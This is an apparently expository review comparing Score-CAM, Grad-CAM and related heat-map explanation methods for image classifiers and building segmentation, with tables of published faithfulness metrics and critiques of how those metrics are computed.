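Score-CAM and Average Drop share errors because both black out the surroundings of a region. Suppose black surroundings raise a classifier's riot score. A tile showing only a bare field in a black frame scores 0.8, and one showing only the market scores 0.7, so Score-CAM gives the field the larger weight. Average Drop then blacks out the surroundings again, the score stays high, and the misleading map does well on the test. Grad-CAM computes its weights without blacking anything out, so its maps would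 benefit from this effect only by chance. Repeating the test with the mean colour or a blur as the fill would be more likely to expose the error.

Later comparisons give some idea of how much this matters. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* used 500 images for each row below, and *Fusion-CAM* used 2,000 in total from ImageNet and PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs that often show several objects.

| Source | Network and images | Average Drop: Grad-CAM, Score-CAM | Deletion: Grad-CAM, Score-CAM |
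|---|---|---|---|
| *One Size Doesn't Fit All* | DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 52.8%, 41.8% | 0.097, 0.233 |
| *One Size Doesn't Fit All* | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 54.1%, 48.9% | 0.093, 0.116 |
| *Fusion-CAM* | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 26.3%, 20.1% | 0.182, 0.211 |
| *Fusion-CAM* | ResNet-50, PASCAL VOC | 11.0%, 3.0% | 0.326, 0.281 |
| *One Size Doesn't Fit All* | ResNet-50, flowers | 33.0%, 38.4% | 0.259, 0.226 |

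On ImageNet, Score-CAM won on Average Drop and lost on deletion in all three comparisons, as expected if the masking it shares with Average Drop helped it. But it won on both measures on PASCAL VOC, and on flowers it lost on Average Drop and won on deletion. *Fusion-CAM* also covers four sets of plant images, and Score-CAM beat Grad-CAM on each measure in five of the paper's six datasets. The shared masking therefore can't explain all of Score-CAM's success.

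The size of the highlighted area may explain some of the rest, since Average Drop rewards maps that highlight more. Wang and colleagues limited this effect by blanking half of the pixels, but if the map's values still dimmed the other half, a flatter map kept an advantage. A method can also have a wide lead on Average Drop without using weights from masked images. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* introduces ADAPT-CAM, a gradient-based method that had an Average Drop of 19.1 per cent on ResNet-50, far below Score-CAM's 48.9. ADAPT-CAM's deletion score of 0.084 was barely better than the 0.088 of Eigen-CAM, which shows the main pattern in the activation maps whatever the class.

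Differences between programs can be as large as differences between methods. XGrad-CAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that averages the gradients with the activations as weights:

$$\alpha^c_k = \sum_{i,j} \frac{A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{i',j'} A^k_{i'j'}}\,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

If the gradient is the same in every cell, this average and Grad-CAM's plain average both equal that gradient. ResNet-50 ends in the same way as ResNet-18, so the two methods should produce identical maps after its last block. But *Fusion-CAM* reports Average Drops of 26.3 and 22.5 per cent for them, and *One Size Doesn't Fit All* reports 54.1 and 64.9 per cent.

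The likely cause is where in the network the programs take the activation maps. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* uses the final convolutional layer. After that layer, ResNet-50 adds a skip connection and applies a ReLU, so the gradient at the layer can vary from cell to cell. If this is the cause, this implementation detail changed Average Drop by 4 and 11 points, while switching from Grad-CAM to Score-CAM changed it by 6 and 5.

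### Buildings seen from above

The most striking result for Score-CAM on overhead images comes from Hammoud, Gizzini and Ghandour (2026), in *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI in Semantic Segmentation*. A segmentation network labels every pixel instead of the whole tile, in this case as building or not building. Class activation maps need a single score to explain, so the usual adaptation adds up the class scores $y^c_{ij}$ of all pixels in a chosen region $M$:

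$$y^c = \sum_{(i,j)\in M} y^c_{ij}$$

The researchers highlighted every pixel with a heat-map value above 0.4, then either removed the highlighted pixels or kept only those. On the unaltered image, the network found 93.6 per cent of the building pixels and wrongly labelled 1.4 per cent of the other pixels as building.

| Method | Removal: fall in building pixels found | Keep-only: fall in building pixels found | Keep-only: other pixels labelled building |
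|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 7.9 points | 38.8 points | 72.9% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 18.5 points | 44.6 points | 59.2% |
| XGrad-CAM | 7.9 points | 40.7 points | 70.8% |
| Score-CAM | 44.5 points | 18.8 points | 45.8% |
| Eigen-CAM | 4.6 points | 46.1 points | 40.3% |
| Ablation-CAM | 8.0 points | 42.5 points | 67.8% |

Score-CAM comes first in both tests by a wide margin. But when every method uses the same threshold, a map with larger bright regions would tend to do better in both tests, and Hammoud and colleagues do not report how much each method highlighted. They also tried four thresholds and chose 0.4 after comparing the results.

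Removing regions has a further weakness in segmentation, because blanking a roof removes what the network has to label. If the network missed all the roof pixels that the mask covered and no others, Score-CAM's fall of 44.5 points would mean that its map covered 48 per cent of the roof pixels the network had found, and Grad-CAM's fall would mean that its map covered 8 per cent. The difference in coverage could therefore produce the whole gap, whatever the network relied on. A fair control would cover equal areas of roof and of surrounding ground at random.

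The last column of the table shows how badly the keep-only test disrupted the network. With only Grad-CAM's pixels visible, it labelled 55 per cent of the building pixels as building, but also 73 per cent of everything else. Large blank areas apparently look like buildings to this network, so a high share of building pixels found proves little. Score-CAM still did best, since it was the only method with a clearly higher share among building pixels (75 per cent) than among the rest (46 per cent). Even so, only 29 per cent of the pixels labelled as building were correct. (The text of the paper puts this precision at 0.94, but its tables and pixel counts give 0.29.)

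In a third test, Hammoud and colleagues kept the highlighted pixels and all true building pixels, and blanked the rest. The network found 86 per cent of the building pixels with Score-CAM's map and 58 per cent with Grad-CAM's, although every roof was visible both times. They conclude that the network uses the ground around buildings. This is plausible, but the blanked ground may also have caused the network to miss building pixels, and Score-CAM may have left more ground visible.

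The pixel counts add up to exactly one image of 512 by 512 pixels, so they describe either a single image or an average over an unstated number of images. *Extending CAM-based XAI methods for Remote Sensing Imagery Segmentation* (Gizzini, Shukor and Ghandour, 2023), an earlier paper with two of the same authors, provides better evidence because it averages over the test set of the WHU building dataset. Removing the highlighted pixels lowered the segmentation score by 13.0 per cent for Score-CAM, 10.3 for Grad-CAM++, 9.2 for Eigen-CAM and about 5 for the other three methods. Keeping only the highlighted pixels lowered it by 46.0 per cent for Score-CAM, 47.5 for Eigen-CAM and 50 to 57 for the rest.

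Score-CAM still came first in both tests, but its lead in the removal test was under 3 points instead of 26. Eigen-CAM moved from last place in that test to third, so the ranking evidently varies between images. Gizzini and colleagues also measured how uncertain the network became when given only the highlighted pixels and the true buildings. Uncertainty rose least with Score-CAM, by 34 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for Grad-CAM and 71 per cent for Eigen-CAM. However, a network that confidently labels blank ground as buildings would also score well on this measure.

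### Why the verdicts differ

Rankings can differ because people want different things from a heat map. Someone extracting objects from an image wants a map that matches each object's outline. Gizzini and colleagues observed that Score-CAM's most relevant pixels lay towards the edges of buildings. If the network relies on the edges and the ground beside them, such a map is faithful to the network but outlines the roof poorly.

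The choice of metric can reverse the ranking of the same heat maps. *Towards Global Interpretability* (Yilmaz and Kavzoglu, 2026) uses 16 metrics to compare three methods of explaining a building segmentation network. Inside the building outlines fell 93 per cent of Guided Grad-CAM's positive values, compared with 30 per cent for GradientSHAP, which averages gradients over altered copies of the image. On Faithfulness Estimate, a removal metric, GradientSHAP scored 0.83 and Guided Grad-CAM 0.40. Guided Grad-CAM includes Guided Backpropagation, which tends to trace edges, and this alone might give it a good score for overlap with buildings.

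The number of images also matters, because a ranking based on a few images can easily be an accident of which ones were chosen. Yilmaz and Kavzoglu computed every metric for one image patch and again for 547 patches. On infidelity, which measures how badly a map predicts the effect of changing the image, GradientSHAP was the best of the three methods on the single patch and by far the worst over all 547.

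In MSTAR, a standard collection of radar images of military vehicles, the vehicle takes up a small part of each image, and Score-CAM and Grad-CAM maps both spill over its edges. Self-Matching CAM multiplies the activation maps by a shrunken copy of the image. It draws much tighter outlines and does better in a keep-only test. But a metal vehicle usually reflects more radar than the ground around it, so multiplying by the image brightens the vehicle in the heat map even if the network relied on something else. The tight outline is therefore weak evidence that the network relied on the vehicle.

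### What the variants change

Most alternatives to Score-CAM keep the weighted sum of activation maps and change how the program finds the weights. Ablation-CAM switches off one activation map inside the network, where Score-CAM masks the image. If $y^c$ is the original logit and $y^c_k$ the logit with map $k$ set to zero, the weight is

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{y^c - y^c_k}{y^c}$$

Switching off one map at a time avoids black regions in the image but normally takes one pass per map through the remaining layers. A standard ResNet18 needs no extra passes, because switching off map $k$ lowers the logit by the map's weight $w^c_k$ times its mean activation.

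Ablation-CAM also addresses the complaint about false confidence, but it can exaggerate the differences between regions. In the earlier example, two maps with mean activations of 1 and 3 added 0.035 and 0.063 to the logit, and Ablation-CAM would rank them correctly. But the final sum multiplies by the activations again, so the second region becomes 5.4 times as bright as the first when it contributed only 1.8 times as much. Score-CAM has a similar problem because its weights also measure the effect of a whole region before the sum multiplies them by the activations.

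ReciproCAM works by position. It keeps the activations of one cell at a time, across all maps, and runs only the remaining layers. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* lists it as 148 times faster than Score-CAM. Because each cell gets its own score, two similar markets no longer have to share a weight. At the last layer of a standard ResNet18, the logit with only cell $(i,j)$ active is

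$$\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij} + b_c = \frac{M_c(i,j)}{Z} + b_c$$

where $b_c$ is a constant and $M_c$ is the original class activation map. ReciproCAM therefore reproduces that map, as do Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM, apart from constants and the treatment of negative values. On such a network, a contest between these methods would compare a map with itself.

Other variants stay closer to Score-CAM. Group-CAM merges the activation maps into groups and masks the image once per group. SS-CAM repeats the masked passes with random noise and averages the scores, which should make the weights more stable but multiplies the running time.

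ScoreCAM++ replaces the rescaling of the masks with a function such as tanh, which keeps small values small. The earlier maps with peaks of 8 and 0.08 get identical masks in Score-CAM, but in ScoreCAM++ their masks would have peaks of about 1 and 0.08. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* reports a much lower Average Drop for ScoreCAM++ on ImageNet, but Average Drop is again the measure most similar to how the method computes its weights.

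Fusion-CAM combines Grad-CAM with Score-CAM. It deletes the dimmest 10 per cent of the Grad-CAM map, weights both maps by the class score each preserves when used as a mask, and adds them. It then compares this sum with the Score-CAM map pixel by pixel, leaning towards the higher value where they agree and towards the average where they differ. The ImageNet results and times per image were:

| Method | Average Drop | Insertion | Deletion | Seconds per image |
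|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 26.3% | 0.612 | 0.182 | 0.03 |
| Score-CAM | 20.1% | 0.649 | 0.211 | 4.04 |
| Group-CAM | 19.3% | 0.655 | 0.179 | 0.50 |
| Fusion-CAM | 13.3% | 0.671 | 0.193 | 4.22 |

Fusion-CAM's largest gain is on Average Drop, but this measure is more directly circular for Fusion-CAM than for Score-CAM, because Fusion-CAM runs the network on the image masked by a whole heat map, exactly as Average Drop does. Fusion-CAM also takes the higher of two values, which makes the map brighter and hides less of the image. Adding the Grad-CAM and Score-CAM maps without any of the refinements already gave an Average Drop of 18.0 per cent.

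Group-CAM is the more useful method for anyone with thousands of tiles, because it was eight times faster than Score-CAM and slightly better on all three measures in the table. But on PlantVillage, a set of leaf photographs, Score-CAM had the lower Average Drop (7.7 against 10.3 per cent) and the better deletion score (0.472 against 0.545). Group-CAM would also save less time on ResNet18, which has 512 activation maps in its last layer, than on ResNet-50, which has 2,048.

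### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers. Its attention layers let every token draw information from all the others. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* applies class activation maps to such networks by arranging the tokens in the positions of their patches. ViT-B/16, a common model, has 14 by 14 patches and 768 numbers per token, which gives 768 maps of 14 by 14 cells. On a tile one kilometre wide, each cell would be 71 metres across, half the width of a ResNet18 cell.

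The Score-CAM formula can be applied unchanged to a vision transformer, but there is less reason to trust the resulting map. Each token mixes information from the whole image, so its position is a weaker guide to where the evidence was. Token values can also be negative, and rescaling them to the range 0 to 1 hides the places with the most negative values, even if the network relies on them.

Many transformers, including the standard ViT-B/16, classify from a separate class token. The last layer's patch-token outputs don't affect the score, so their gradients are zero and Grad-CAM has to use an earlier point in the network. Score-CAM still produces a map from these outputs, but its masks come from values that the classifier doesn't use.

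*One Size Doesn't Fit All* includes ImageNet results for two methods that don't use activation maps, RISE and Attention Rollout. RISE averages thousands of random masks, weighting each by the class score the model gives the masked image. Attention Rollout multiplies a transformer's attention weights together across its layers. DINOv2 is a transformer trained on images without labels.

| Method | ViT-B/16: Average Drop | ViT-B/16: deletion | DINOv2: Average Drop | DINOv2: deletion |
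|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 30.7% | 0.585 | 13.2% | 0.533 |
| Score-CAM | 29.1% | 0.580 | 20.2% | 0.357 |
| RISE | 20.2% | 0.484 | 17.7% | 0.315 |
| Attention Rollout | 21.7% | 0.494 | 8.8% | 0.319 |

RISE and Attention Rollout did better than Score-CAM in every column. But Attention Rollout ignores the class, so it would give the same map for riot and non-riot. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* points out that a token can also receive much attention without affecting the answer.

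For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, a variant called gScoreCAM uses gradients to pick the most promising channels and computes Score-CAM weights only for those. The same review reports that this cuts the running time to about an eighth and still localises objects well. However, the heat map depends on the wording of the text, which the user chooses.

### Which method suits which task

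For a classifier that ends in global average pooling and one layer of weights, the original class activation map is the best starting point. It divides the logit exactly among the cells of the last layer and takes almost no extra time. Score-CAM can provide a second check on which regions are sufficient on their own. If the network has several layers after the last activation maps, the logit can't be divided exactly in this way, and the case for Score-CAM is stronger because it measures the effect of whole regions.

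Score-CAM also suits deployed systems that allow forward passes but don't provide gradients, as long as the activation maps are accessible. If only the output is available, RISE still works. Group-CAM is worth trying when a study needs masked scores for many tiles or many retrained networks.

For outlining objects, for instance to produce rough training labels, the method should be chosen by how well its heat maps overlap with annotated outlines. LayerCAM may suit this task better than Score-CAM because it combines fine detail from early layers with class evidence from later ones. For tiles with many similar objects, a method that gives each cell of the feature map its own weight is preferable, provided the network has layers that treat positions differently.

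Telling two similar classes apart requires a different class score. Finer-CAM explains the difference between the logits of the chosen class and a similar one, and *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* reports that this improved localisation for Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and Score-CAM on photographs of birds. For a riot classifier, any of these methods can use the riot logit minus the non-riot logit as the score.

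Warnke and Runfola's network may have extra layers after the pooling, so Grad-CAM and Score-CAM could produce different maps for it. Grad-CAM would add less than a minute of computing for all 6,490 test tiles. One could then remove the same share of each tile in three separate ways, using the Grad-CAM map, using the Score-CAM map, and at random. Comparing the results would show whether Score-CAM's 512 extra passes per tile help it find places that matter more to this network.
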